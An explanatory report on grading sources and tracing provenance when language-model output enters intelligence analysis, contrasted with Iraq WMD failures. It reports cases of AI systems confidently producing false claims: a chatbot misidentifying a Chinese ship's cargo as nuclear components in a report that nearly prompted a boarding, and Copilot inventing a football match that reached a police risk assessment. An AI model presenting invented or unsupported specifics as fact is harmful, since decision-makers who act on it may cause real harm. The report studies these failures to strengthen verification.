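# Source grading and provenance for AI model outputs in intelligence analysis

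## What is a confabulated output, and how does a report reach a decision-maker?

Intelligence analysts turn collected information, much of it secret and some of it false, into judgments that ministers, officials and military commanders can act on. They have always had to deal with informants who lie and interpreters who make mistakes, and intelligence services have developed methods for doing so. Analysts grade both the source of a report and the particular item in it. They keep a provenance record, which shows where a claim came from and every step that changed it. For harder questions, they use structured analytic techniques, which are written procedures for testing an explanation against its rivals.

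Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now do part of this work, and they introduce a kind of error that the older methods were not designed to address. A confabulation, which many writers call a hallucination, is a specific, fluent statement by a model that neither the model's evidence nor the facts support. It may be a date, a serial number, a quotation or the name of a ship's owner. The danger is practical. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, described US forces making plans to act against a Chinese ship because of a false report that AI had helped to produce.

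### From an informant to a minister

In an imaginary case, a clerk at a freight company tells a case officer, the official who handles a secret informant, that fourteen crates of vacuum pumps have gone to a plant outside town. Someone had already requested information about the plant, because collection normally starts with a request. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, lists the steps in this process as direction, collection, processing, exploitation and dissemination. The clerk's report counts as human intelligence. ODNI's *What is Intelligence?* lists five other disciplines: intercepted signals, imagery, physical measurements, open sources and geospatial information.

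The case officer writes up the conversation, perhaps with an interpreter's help, and the agency issues it as a raw report, which contains what one source supplied before anyone has weighed it against other evidence. The first check happens at this stage, and only the collecting agency can do it properly, because only it knows who the clerk is. Officers who do not handle the clerk should ask whether a freight clerk could have seen those crates, whether the interpreter got the words right, and whether a hostile service might be feeding the story. The agency attaches their answer to the report as a grade, for which many services use the two-part Admiralty Code.

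Some raw reports then go straight to a department or a military headquarters. For those, the agency's vetting is the last organised check before somebody acts.

The slower route leads to a finished product, an assessment in which analysts have weighed several sources and drawn judgments. A specialist first checks whether enriching uranium requires pumps of this type and what else a plant might do with them. Then an analyst compares the clerk's item with satellite photographs, customs records and intercepted calls. Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister and the National Security Council, likens analysis to fitting the pieces of a jigsaw together, and assessment to understanding the picture when some pieces are missing. Analysts should also seek corroboration at this stage, meaning support from a source whose errors are independent of the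 clerk's. A photograph of lorries at the gate is weaker support than it looks, because it shows that lorries came but not what was in the crates.

In Britain, the Joint Intelligence Committee, a group of senior representatives from across government, then examines and endorses the assessments. In the United States, several agencies may coordinate on one product before it goes to what ODNI calls its customers: the president, the National Security Council, heads of departments, senior commanders and Congress. Good customers also ask questions about what they receive. ODNI evaluates hundreds of finished products against its analytic standards, surveys thousands of analysts and managers, and reports the results to Congress every year. This may improve later assessments, but it is little help to a commander who has already read about the pumps.

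Very few of the people on this route deal with the clerk. The vetting officers know the informant, the specialist knows about pumps, and the committee knows the policy question. Each depends on text passed on by the one before.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns probabilities. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token in its vocabulary, the function computes how likely that token is to come next. A separate routine picks one, usually with some randomness, and adds it to the text, and then the calculation runs again. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the steps:

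P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

Here each x is a token and the bar means "given". During training, developers run huge amounts of text through the function and adjust its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Later rounds of training reward useful and accurate answers. Current models can also work through a problem at length and use search tools before they answer, but they still produce the answer one token at a time.

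Suppose a draft ends mid-sentence with "The crates arrived at the plant on". A date nearly always comes next in sentences like this. If the clerk's report is in the input and gives 3 March, a good model puts almost all the probability on 3 March. If the report gives no date, a well-trained model may favour wording such as "an unknown date". Or the probability may be spread over many dates, and the sampling routine picks one of them, such as "9 March", which looks the same on the page as a date supported by evidence. The model then bases the rest of the text partly on that date, so the next sentence may put the delivery "a week after the minister's visit", an invented detail that fits the invented date.

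Confabulated details are hard for readers to notice. People usually need some effort to give exact details. Someone who gives a part number has probably seen the part, or at least a document about it, so readers reasonably treat precision as a sign of knowledge. But a model can produce an exact date as easily as a vague one. The model's internal probabilities may reflect some doubt, but the finished sentence does not show them.

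The random choice of tokens can also make a result hard to repeat. Johansson and Riihonen (2025), in *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models*, asked Microsoft's Copilot which military documents would benefit from summaries, then held the same conversation on another day and got additional suggestions, for no apparent reason. They regarded this inconsistency as a major concern for any military use. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which is now old. Changes in a list of suggestions are harmless in themselves, but they would be more serious in a list of what fourteen crates contained.

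In retrieval, a search finds documents that bear on the question, software places their text in the model's input, and the model generates an answer that depends on those documents and can cite them. *SMARTBOOK* (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes an early system of this kind built for analysts. It grouped news articles into events, generated questions about each event, extracted relevant claims from the articles and wrote short summaries with links to the sources. When asked whether Russia was positioning forces for further action in Ukraine, GPT-4 on its own returned a statement that it could not provide real-time information. On the same question, the system produced a paragraph about Russian troops arriving in the town of Slavutych.

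An expert analyst who edited SmartBook's summaries to an acceptable standard removed less than 2.5 per cent of the generated text and spent most of the effort adding evidence. That is a good result for a first draft, but it measures what one editor would accept, which is a looser test than tracing every sentence to its source article.

Retrieval does not change how a model generates text. The retrieved documents make statements that agree with them more likely, but the model can still produce statements they do not contain. Citations are often generated the same way. A search may also return an outdated or false document, and a model that follows it closely will repeat the error and cite a source for it.

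### Five faults that call for different checks

People tend to call any error in a model's output a hallucination. That word is too broad for someone who has to catch the error before a commander reads it, because a check that exposes one kind of error can miss another. The table uses the same example of the clerk and the pumps.

| Fault | Example | Check that can expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Confabulation | The draft names a supplier in Hamburg. No report mentions any supplier. | Look for the passage behind the claim. There is none. |
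| Misreading a real document | The clerk spoke of fourteen crates. The summary has fourteen pumps. | Read the claim beside the original passage. |
| Stale data | The summary takes the plant's owner from an old register. The plant has since changed hands. | Check the date of the information and search for anything newer. |
| False source, faithfully summarised | The clerk made up the delivery for money. The summary repeats it exactly. | Examine the clerk's access, motives and record, and seek independent corroboration. |
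| Wrong inference from true facts | The pumps arrived, and the draft concludes that the plant enriches uranium. It freeze-dries coffee. | Test other explanations of the same facts. |

Vetting the clerk will not expose the error about the Hamburg supplier, because the clerk did not mention one. Comparing the summary with the raw report will expose that error but not the clerk's lie. An analyst can confirm every fact in the last row and still send the minister a false warning about uranium.

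In practice, it is sometimes impossible to tell whether a garbled figure is a misreading or an invention. A model may also add a true detail that appears in none of its documents, such as the correct name of the river beside the plant, because its training text contained it. This case falls outside all five categories and is not a confabulation by the definition above, but the analyst cannot tell it from one by looking at the page and has to treat it the same way until a source turns up.

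Reddy and colleagues interviewed ten analysts before building SmartBook. As the study summarises their views, the analysts did not draw these distinctions. Eight tended to trust AI for the same reasons they would trust a human colleague, and six favoured a hands-off approach, which they compared to reviewing a junior colleague's work. The comparison is natural but slightly dangerous, because a supervisor reviewing junior staff mostly expects misreadings and weak inferences, and seldom has to consider whether they invented a supplier.

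Stale data can do as much harm as invented data. In late February 2026 a missile hit a school in Iran and killed an estimated 120 children. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* relays a Los Angeles Times account in which investigators found two central failures: somebody missed an analyst's note about the site, and the military's systems did not share data with each other. In that account the right information existed but did not reach the people who needed it. Nothing in it depends on a model having invented anything, so a search for confabulations would not have prevented the strike.

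### Where models now enter the chain

Five years ago, people did nearly all the reading and writing at each stage between the clerk and the minister, but that is no longer true of any stage.

Models were used early on to collect and sort material. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 74 studies and found models writing search queries, extracting names and places from unstructured text, combining sources and drafting preliminary reports. Some systems choose their own search tools and run them in sequence. The research has concentrated on collection and analysis and paid far less attention to verification, reporting and dissemination, the stages where most of the checks described above take place. More than twenty of the studies raised concerns about confabulation, but only one had measured how often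 it happened in a complete open-source intelligence system.

The CIA tested some 300 AI projects in a single year, including data processing and language translation, according to The Decoder's *CIA plans to integrate AI assistants into all analysis platforms*. The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it* describes the agency's OSIRIS platform, which summarizes large volumes of open-source material and answers analysts' questions through a chatbot. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that US Central Command used Anthropic's Claude for intelligence assessments and target identification during the strikes on Iran.

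Drafting is the newest step to use AI. Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) quotes Ellis as saying that AI assistants will "help draft key judgments, edit for clarity and compare drafts against tradecraft standards". Accounts of that first report differ. Defense One reports that the agency used AI to generate it, while Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) reports that it was written with no human involvement. If nobody checked the draft against its sources before release, the report had one fewer check than usual. Under Ellis's plan, the same assistants would also help write drafts and test them against the standards, and a second pass by a similar model is not obviously independent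 of the first.

Some machine-generated intelligence already reaches the top of government before any person has examined it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles US imagery and mapping, circulates products labelled "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reported that the agency's director, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, said in June 2025 that no people take part in producing them and that their readers include combat commanders and the president. The agency's AI work centres on images and video, so its typical error would be labelling a lorry as a missile launcher rather than inventing a sentence.

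Palmieri and colleagues recommend a more cautious arrangement for now, in which models help with collection and sorting while analysts remain responsible for verification, reporting and decision support. The CIA and the imagery agency have both used models for more than collection and sorting in at least some products.

### Why an early error is harder to see later

The clerk's story might pass through such a chain as follows. The case officer's recording contains no date, but a translation model adds one, 9 March. An extraction tool copies the translation into a database row with columns for item, quantity, place and date, but none for uncertainty. A fusion tool, which matches records from different sources, finds a satellite photograph of lorries at the plant on 10 March. A drafting model then writes that imagery is consistent with the informant's account. An analyst compares the draft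 with the database and the photograph and finds that all three agree.

Only the translation model confabulated. Every later tool worked correctly on a bad input, so by the second step the error was a faithful summary of a false source rather than a confabulation. A check that compares each output with the text immediately before it will pass every stage except the first. The photograph makes matters worse because the match looks like independent support but depends on the invented date.

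Finding the error requires going back to the recording, and fewer people can do that as the report moves towards the decision-maker. A member of the Joint Intelligence Committee is unlikely to know the clerk's language or to have the recording at hand. People cut hedges as they shorten summaries, but they tend to keep a firm date because it looks useful. The error also becomes harder to correct. A translator who notices it on the first day only has to delete two words. A month later, someone has to trace every database row, summary and briefing that used 9 March, and then tell the people who have already acted on it.

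## What has happened when a model's invention entered an intelligence report?

The most serious known case resembles the clerk's story but went further. Lillis and Cohen reported for CNN on 18 September 2026 that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. The intelligence report said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. US forces were preparing to board the ship when officials discovered that a chatbot had misidentified its cargo.

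### The Chinese ship

An analyst in US special operations had some intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined open-source material with secret signals intelligence that the government already held, and produced the conclusion about nuclear components. Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), which relays CNN's account, adds that the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, and sent it up the chain of command.

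Commanders treated the report as accurate. Armed personnel prepared to board, and military aircraft took off. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely, found that AI had helped generate it, and called off the boarding. The ship continued on its commercial voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

All of this comes from sources CNN did not name, and not all of them confirmed every part. According to a long extract from CNN's text in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), four sources described the plans to intercept the ship, and two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board. One of those two, and another person familiar with the incident, said that planes were in the air. The two phrases that made the headlines, that the report was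 "entirely false" and that it "almost started a war", both came from a single source.

Four sources is a respectable number for a story about a secret operation. Unlike CNN's reporters, though, readers can't judge what each source was in a position to see, or whether the four watched events separately or all read the same internal account afterwards. If they all read the same account, they would count for little more than one source. The remark about nearly starting a war deserves the most caution, since it is one person's opinion about how China would have reacted. The Maritime Executive expected a boarding to cause a significant diplomatic incident, which seems a safer description.

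Other outlets retold the story within days, and some details changed. In The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*, a special operations analyst discovers that AI had generated the report. In CNN's account, officials discovered this, and the analyst was the one who had used the chatbot. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) says the analyst misidentified the cargo, while CNN says the chatbot did. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026) attributes the armed personnel and the aircraft to all four sources together, which makes both details look better supported than they are. Raw Story reports that the Pentagon declined to comment, while Ynet reports that it did not respond.

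These are ordinary slips by people summarising someone else's article, but they happened even though nothing was secret and the original was easy to check online. Anyone who counted the articles as separate confirmations would have been counting CNN several times, a mistake analysts call circular reporting.

The analyst's unit is also slightly uncertain. Raw Story places the analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii-based headquarters for special operations in that region, while Ynet says the analyst was at Special Operations Command, working with information from the Pacific headquarters. CNN's phrase in the Slashdot extract, "a special operations command analyst", fits either version.

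### What nobody has established about the ship report

CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying. Ynet reported that it was also unclear whether the analyst used a commercial chatbot or a system built for the government. The tool could apparently draw on classified signals intelligence, so it seems unlikely to have been a public website, though it could have been a commercial model running inside a government network. The distinction may not matter much for this kind of error, since a former senior US official told CNN that the government's internal tools are not necessarily very different from commercial products.

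None of these accounts mentions a grade on the report, for either the source or the item. An honest grade would have been hard to assign, because the usual questions about access and past record concern a person or a sensor, and the claim about nuclear components came from neither. It is also unknown whether the report carried a notice that AI had helped write it. Officials learned that AI was involved only when they looked into the report, so a notice was probably missing or easy to overlook.

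It is also uncertain whether the chatbot confabulated in the strict sense. CNN reported that it "inaccurately identified the material", which could also describe misreading an abbreviation or part number. Or the chatbot could have read the text correctly and drawn the wrong conclusion, since many industrial goods have both nuclear and ordinary uses. Someone with the underlying intelligence could spot an invented item in minutes, but catching a bad inference about a real item takes a specialist.

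An officer who went back to the manifest and found only "machine parts" could not have concluded that the ship was innocent, because smugglers falsify manifests. But the officer could have asked which intercept or document pointed to a nuclear programme. If the claim had a basis, someone should have been able to produce the passage.

The report was probably more convincing because a finding that draws on both open sources and intercepts looks corroborated. But a single model combined them here, and nobody has said that either kind of source mentioned nuclear components on its own.

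The format probably helped as well. Schuler (2026) writes in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* that the familiar layout apparently made the analysis look like a conventional intelligence product. Commanders have good reason to trust that layout, because a report in the standard form normally takes some work to produce and has passed through people who vetted a source or weighed one report against another. A model can put any text into that form in seconds. The ship report seems to have had the standard form without the vetting, although a reviewer whom CNN's sources did not mention may have approved it.

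Knowing why officials took a closer look would help a great deal. If the military always reviews the evidence before a boarding, it has a final check that worked, though uncomfortably late. If one officer happened to have doubts, the same report might get through on another day. Schuler relays CNN's finding that different organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying what the systems produce. That makes a dependable review somewhat less likely, but doesn't rule it out.

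### The senators' letter

Within days, three senior Democratic senators wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to ask for an investigation. Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons lead their party on the Senate's intelligence, armed services and defence spending panels respectively. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) quotes their letter at length. The senators wanted inspectors general, the departments' internal watchdogs, to have unrestricted access to examine both the ship case and a missile strike on Minab, in Iran. They also asked whether AI-enabled targeting had produced other significant, undisclosed failures, and called for more of the findings to be published.

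The letter adds political weight to the ship story but no new evidence. The senators cited a public report and were appropriately careful to write of "potential AI-hallucination". Warner's position normally gives him access to classified briefings, so the senators' reliance on press reports suggests either that nobody had briefed them or that they could not disclose a briefing.

In their letter, they blamed policy as well as software. They criticised the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, a 2024 directive on AI in national security, and attacked a Pentagon strategy that in their view treats governance as an obstacle to speed. They also wanted tradecraft standards to ensure that "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors", a standard no intelligence service has met for human errors. It might be more useful to require that a person see the evidence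 for a model's claim before anyone launches an operation based on it.

By early December 2026, no inspector general was known to have published findings on the ship, and the Pentagon was not known to have answered the letter publicly. The government has neither confirmed nor denied the detailed press account of the case.

### A football match that never took place

A British case has a much fuller official record. Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, were due to play Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. In mid-October the city's Safety Advisory Group, which brings together the council, the police and other services, decided that no visiting fans should attend. West Midlands Police had advised that the match was high risk, and the force's intelligence for the group referred to an earlier game between Maccabi and West Ham United, a London club, that never took place.

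Members of Parliament on the Home Affairs Committee asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, where the game had come from. He first pointed to social media scraping, the automated collection of posts. On 6 January 2026 he told the committee that an officer had searched a system used by football officers across the country, found nothing relevant, and then turned to Google. He denied that the force had used AI. In a letter that became public on 14 January, he acknowledged that the false result had come from Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. He said he had learned this only the previous Friday, while the force was preparing its response to an official inspection. He apologised and said he had honestly believed his earlier answer.

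If the account of the search is right, the police's national database of football intelligence had no record of a Maccabi game against West Ham. That result was useful, because it is fair evidence that no such game took place. The officer seems to have treated it as a gap to fill, as people under pressure to complete a file often do, and a chatbot will usually produce something to fill it.

The changing explanations also suggest that there was no provenance record. Copilot's result should have carried a note of the tool, the question and the date from the moment it entered the file. Without that note, a chief constable had to reconstruct the origin of a single sentence months later, and gave Parliament wrong answers in the process. The ship case may have had a similar gap, since officials also had to find out that AI was involved.

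The invented match was one of several faults in the force's work. Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, who oversees police inspections in England and Wales, reported to the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, in January 2026. Cooke found that confirmation bias had shaped the force's work, with officers looking for evidence to support a ban instead of basing the decision on the evidence. The force had overstated the threat from Maccabi's fans and understated the threat to them, and several of its claims about disorder at Maccabi's match in Amsterdam in November 2024 were exaggerated or untrue. Mahmood told the House of Commons that she no longer had confidence in Guildford, who retired two days later.

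So Copilot probably did not cause the ban. The argument for it relied more on the Amsterdam disorder, which people had distorted themselves. The case is better evidence of how an invention can go unnoticed. The imaginary match suited a conclusion that officers already favoured, and most people check a convenient fact less carefully than an awkward one. Filtering only the model's output would have removed the match but left the exaggerations about Amsterdam.

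### Minab: a real record, out of date

The Minab strike in the senators' letter is the school strike described earlier, which many early commentators also treated as an AI failure. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) described critics as eager to blame the technology for more than 150 deaths. Former military officials and people familiar with parts of the bombing campaign told Albergotti that humans were at fault.

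Later reporting gives a more specific cause. According to Air Force Times, sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command had based its targeting coordinates on outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied the data without updating it to show the school. The Los Angeles Times account, relayed by The Decoder, fits this explanation, because the analyst's note that was missed could have led someone to correct the record.

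Somebody could have traced the coordinates to a real database entry and found an exact match. That check would expose a made-up football fixture, but it would not have flagged the school. At Minab, it would have been more useful to ask how old the entry was and whether anything newer contradicted it.

Software may still have contributed in another way. Air Force Times, citing The Washington Post, reported that the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours, when US forces hit more than 1,000 targets. At that pace a person has little time to question any one of them, and investigators and others have asked whether a human verified this one. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) mentions press reports that cite US officials and blame old intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings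 by 26 November. Palantir, which makes the Maven targeting system, says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Outdated intelligence is the best-supported explanation so far, but an official inquiry could still add to it.

### Which check could have worked, and which did

| Case | Checks that could have caught the error | What did catch it |
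|---|---|---|
| Chinese ship | Ask for the passage that mentions nuclear components. If it exists, have a specialist say what else the goods are for. | Officials examined the report shortly before the planned boarding. |
| West Midlands Police | Look up the match in either club's results, and treat the empty police search as evidence. | Outside scrutiny after the ban exposed the match. The force traced it to Copilot while preparing for the inspection. |
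| Minab school | Check the age of the target record, compare it with recent imagery, and pass on the analyst's note. | Nothing did before the strike. |

Most of the checks in the middle column are old and take little effort. Looking up a football result takes a minute, and asking for the passage behind a claim takes little longer if someone kept the documents. In the ship and football cases, the writers did not catch the error before passing the material on. In the football case, the decision had already taken effect by the time others caught it.

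Three cases can't show how often this happens. The public learned about the ship because someone found the error and people then talked to reporters, and about the football match because Parliament kept asking questions. An invented detail that supported a correct decision, or a wrong decision that nobody reviewed, would not come to light in these ways. According to The Maritime Executive, CNN's sources said that comparable errors had happened before the ship report but didn't say how many.

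## What let false sources through before the Iraq war?

The intelligence on Iraq's weapons is far better documented than the ship report, which the public knows about almost entirely through unnamed officials. Three inquiries examined the Iraq files after American and British forces invaded in March 2003 and did not find the weapons they expected. The US Senate's intelligence committee reported on 9 July 2004 that the agencies' main judgments “either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting” (quoted in Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). Britain's Committee of Privy Counsellors, chaired by Lord Butler, published its *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) five days later. The fullest account is the *Case Study* of Iraq by the WMD Commission, an inquiry that Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb led for President George W. Bush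 and completed in 2005.

The two American inquiries focused on the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which set out the US agencies' joint view. The agencies stated with “high confidence” that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most of them judged that it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. All three claims were wrong. Some of the evidence came from liars and forgers, and analysts misread some of the genuine evidence.

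### How Curveball's story travelled

The claim that Iraq had mobile factories for germ weapons came almost entirely from one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer codenamed Curveball. The Americans learned of him in early 2000 through a foreign intelligence service, which the commission did not name. Leading to War's *How did the U.S. government lead its people to war?* cites a Los Angeles Times report that the service was Germany's. The Germans would not let American officers question Curveball, saying that he refused to speak to Americans. They questioned him themselves and passed the results to Defense HUMINT, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) that handled human sources. Between January 2000 and September 2001, Defense HUMINT sent out almost 100 reports from him.

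Defense HUMINT did not try to vet him. Its officials saw the service as a “conduit” and thought analysts should decide whether to believe him. But analysts could judge only whether his story was consistent and technically plausible. Like the later readers of the freight clerk's report, they were in a poor position to vet the man himself.

Doubts about Curveball began early. In May 2000 a Defense Department officer on loan to the CIA met him to test his claim that he had been present at a germ weapons accident. The test was inconclusive, but the officer noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the Germans had given his lack of English as a reason for keeping Americans away. By early 2001 the Germans were calling him “out of control” and could not find him. That year two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures showed a wall across the path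 his mobile factories were supposed to take. CIA analysts discounted this, speculating that Iraq had put up the wall temporarily to deceive satellites. In April 2002 another service that received his reports wrote that it was inclined to believe much of what he said, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

The strongest warning came in the autumn of 2002, around the time the agencies finished the estimate, when a CIA division chief had lunch with a representative of the German service and asked for access to Curveball. The representative replied that Curveball was “crazy”, had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be inventing his story, and added that the service would deny this if asked officially. The division chief, who did not know how much depended on Curveball, said later that he had passed the warning on but thought it “no big deal” because he assumed that plenty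 of other evidence supported the same judgment.

At a meeting in December, a CIA group chief who dealt with the German service argued with a CIA weapons analyst about Curveball. The group chief said that nobody had vetted him, and that the supposed corroboration showed only that he had visited the places he described. The analyst answered that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The official who had called the meeting relied on the analyst's expertise and wrote a summary that played down the objections.

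That summary also said that American contractors had replicated Curveball's design and that it worked, and listed this as a reason to believe him. *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006) reports that the arms control specialist Milton Leitenberg looked into this and concluded that nobody had built a replica. Apparently there were only drawings, and a drawing made from an informant's description is not further evidence that the description is true.

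Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the case against Iraq to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003, after spending days removing doubtful material from the speech. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, he showed illustrations of the mobile laboratories and described an accident that killed 12 Iraqis. Curveball was the main source for both. The division chief told investigators that he had warned the CIA's deputy director, John McLaughlin, in a meeting, and had mentioned the problem to its director, George Tenet, by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin did not remember the meeting, and Tenet said that they had not discussed Curveball. Nobody passed the criticism on to Powell. The WMD Commission could not fully reconcile the officials' accounts, but it found that the criticism became milder as it rose through the CIA and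 as people put it in writing.

After the invasion, investigators interviewed Curveball's former supervisors and learned that he had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began there. Travel records showed that he was outside Iraq when the accident supposedly happened. The CIA finally questioned him in March 2004, and he could not explain the wall. The agencies withdrew his reports two months later.

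### A warning that did not reach the report

In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claim about mobile factories to "multiple sensitive sources". There were four, and three of them had supplied one report each. One of the three, an asylum seeker, recanted in October 2003. The second passed on information from a person the Americans never identified. The third came through the Iraqi National Congress, an exile group opposed to Saddam Hussein, and was already on record as a fabricator.

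Defense HUMINT had debriefed this man in February 2002. The CIA and a foreign service soon concluded that he was making things up. In May, Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, which warns readers that a source has invented material. By July analysts were using his report again, and it then went into the October estimate and Powell's speech.

The notice failed because it went out as a separate message. Defense HUMINT did not withdraw the original report or attach the warning to it, so an analyst who opened the report in July saw no warning. To spot the problem, the analyst had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man, which was often impossible to tell from the report itself. Even a Defense HUMINT official who had seen the notice attended two meetings on Powell's speech without realising that one passage came from the fabricator.

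Correcting the finished products was harder still, because the agencies had no system that recorded which products relied on which reports. The CIA later judged that informants from the Iraqi National Congress had a “negligible” effect on the overall assessments. That seems fair for this man, who contributed a single report, but he did harm by making Curveball look corroborated.

The British government published a claim that Iraq could use some chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. The claim came through an informant whom MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, considered established and reliable, partly because other evidence had supported his reports on other subjects. But he had not seen the weapons himself, and he was quoting someone new who had no such record. After the war, MI6 told Butler's committee that the report was in doubt.

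An article published by the CIA quotes Butler's finding that British assessments put more weight on some human reports “than they could reasonably bear”. It adds that limited resources and demand for Iraq intelligence had strained MI6's quality control.

Details could impress readers even when their likely origin was obvious. One source described glass spheres filled with poison gas. MI6 thought the source credible, even while noting that the spheres closely resembled a fictional weapon in the film *The Rock*. Jervis (2017), in *The mother of all post-mortems*, cites this as a favourite anecdote from Britain's later Iraq Inquiry.

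### Forged papers and real tubes

The story that Iraq was buying uranium from Niger began with three reports that a foreign intelligence service gave the CIA in late 2001 and early 2002. One offered the “verbatim text” of an agreement for 500 tons. The CIA sent Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador, to Niger to ask about it, and a former prime minister there denied knowing of any such contract. In its report on the trip, the CIA described Wilson as “a contact with excellent access who does not have an established reporting record”. Readers could not tell from this description that he was a former American diplomat whom the agency had sent to Niger.

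On 9 October 2002 an Italian journalist gave the US embassy in Rome a set of papers about the deal. The State Department's intelligence bureau soon had serious doubts about them and told the other agencies. The CIA officers who received the papers kept no copies, and the CIA's weapons analysts did not obtain any for several months. Meanwhile, the analysts kept using the old reporting to answer senior officials' questions and did not mention the doubts. Bush referred to Iraq's search for African uranium in his State of the Union address on 28 January 2003, citing the British government.

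When the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) received the papers, it immediately recognised them as forgeries. They had faulty letterheads and false signatures, and cited an out-of-date law. They also mentioned a meeting on “Wednesday, July 7, 2000”, but a calendar shows that date was a Friday. The CIA then concluded that its original reports had come from the same forgeries, and withdrew those reports in April. An analyst who compared the papers with the earlier reports would therefore have found that they agreed, but this would not have confirmed either.

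In the case of the aluminium tubes, the evidence was genuine but the CIA and DIA misinterpreted it. In 2001 Iraq tried to buy tens of thousands of high-strength tubes, and the Americans got samples from a shipment seized on its way there. The CIA and DIA thought the tubes were rotors for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Department of Energy, which has the US government's main nuclear expertise, correctly thought they were for rockets. The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those in a rocket that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996.

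Army specialists in conventional weapons reassured the CIA by saying that the tubes were a poor choice for rockets. But their two main rocket analysts did not know the dimensions of the Iraqi rocket, which the Department of Energy had published in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the CIA refused because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges. In the estimate, the agencies treated the price of up to $17.50 per tube as a sign of how much Iraq wanted them, although an American manufacturer quoted $19.27 for a less precise version.

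When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, American analysts called this a cover story. They could then treat evidence for rockets as evidence of deception, and nothing Iraq said could count against the theory that the tubes were for centrifuges. Analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to address this fault, which checking where the tubes came from could not have exposed.

### How the doubts disappeared

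The estimate gave readers little help in judging these sources. In it, the agencies called Curveball a defector they had “deemed credible”. They apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible, but most readers would think the man himself was reliable. An analyst with several CIA reports on one subject usually could not even tell from the text whether they came from several people or from the same person several times.

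That defect makes circular reporting easy. Foreign services shared reports, and even analysis, without identifying the sources, and the WMD Commission thought this was one reason so many governments agreed about Iraq. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the president's morning briefing, where a run of short articles on one topic looked like growing confirmation even when they all used the same source. Answers to officials' follow-up questions often appeared as further articles, which added to that impression.

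Doubts also disappeared when analysts built one judgment on another, which the commission called layering. Suppose the first of three judgments is 80 per cent likely to be true, and each later one is 80 per cent likely if those before it are true. The chance that all three are true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. A reader who is told only that the last judgment is 80 per cent likely will be far too confident.

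Analysts built the chemical weapons judgment on satellite pictures of lorries at Iraqi ammunition depots. They took the lorries to be moving chemical munitions, inferred that Iraq had already distributed such weapons to its forces, and concluded that it had therefore made much of its stock in the past year. The lorries were probably on ordinary military business. Activity at the depots may have seemed to rise only because the satellites had begun photographing them more often, and the analysts did not know how much more often.

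Through layering, false reports on one subject also raised analysts' confidence in judgments about another. A senior analyst of chemical weapons told the commission that he and his colleagues had been “drifting” towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's invented reports on germ weapons then pushed them back, because they reasoned that a country hiding germ weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too.

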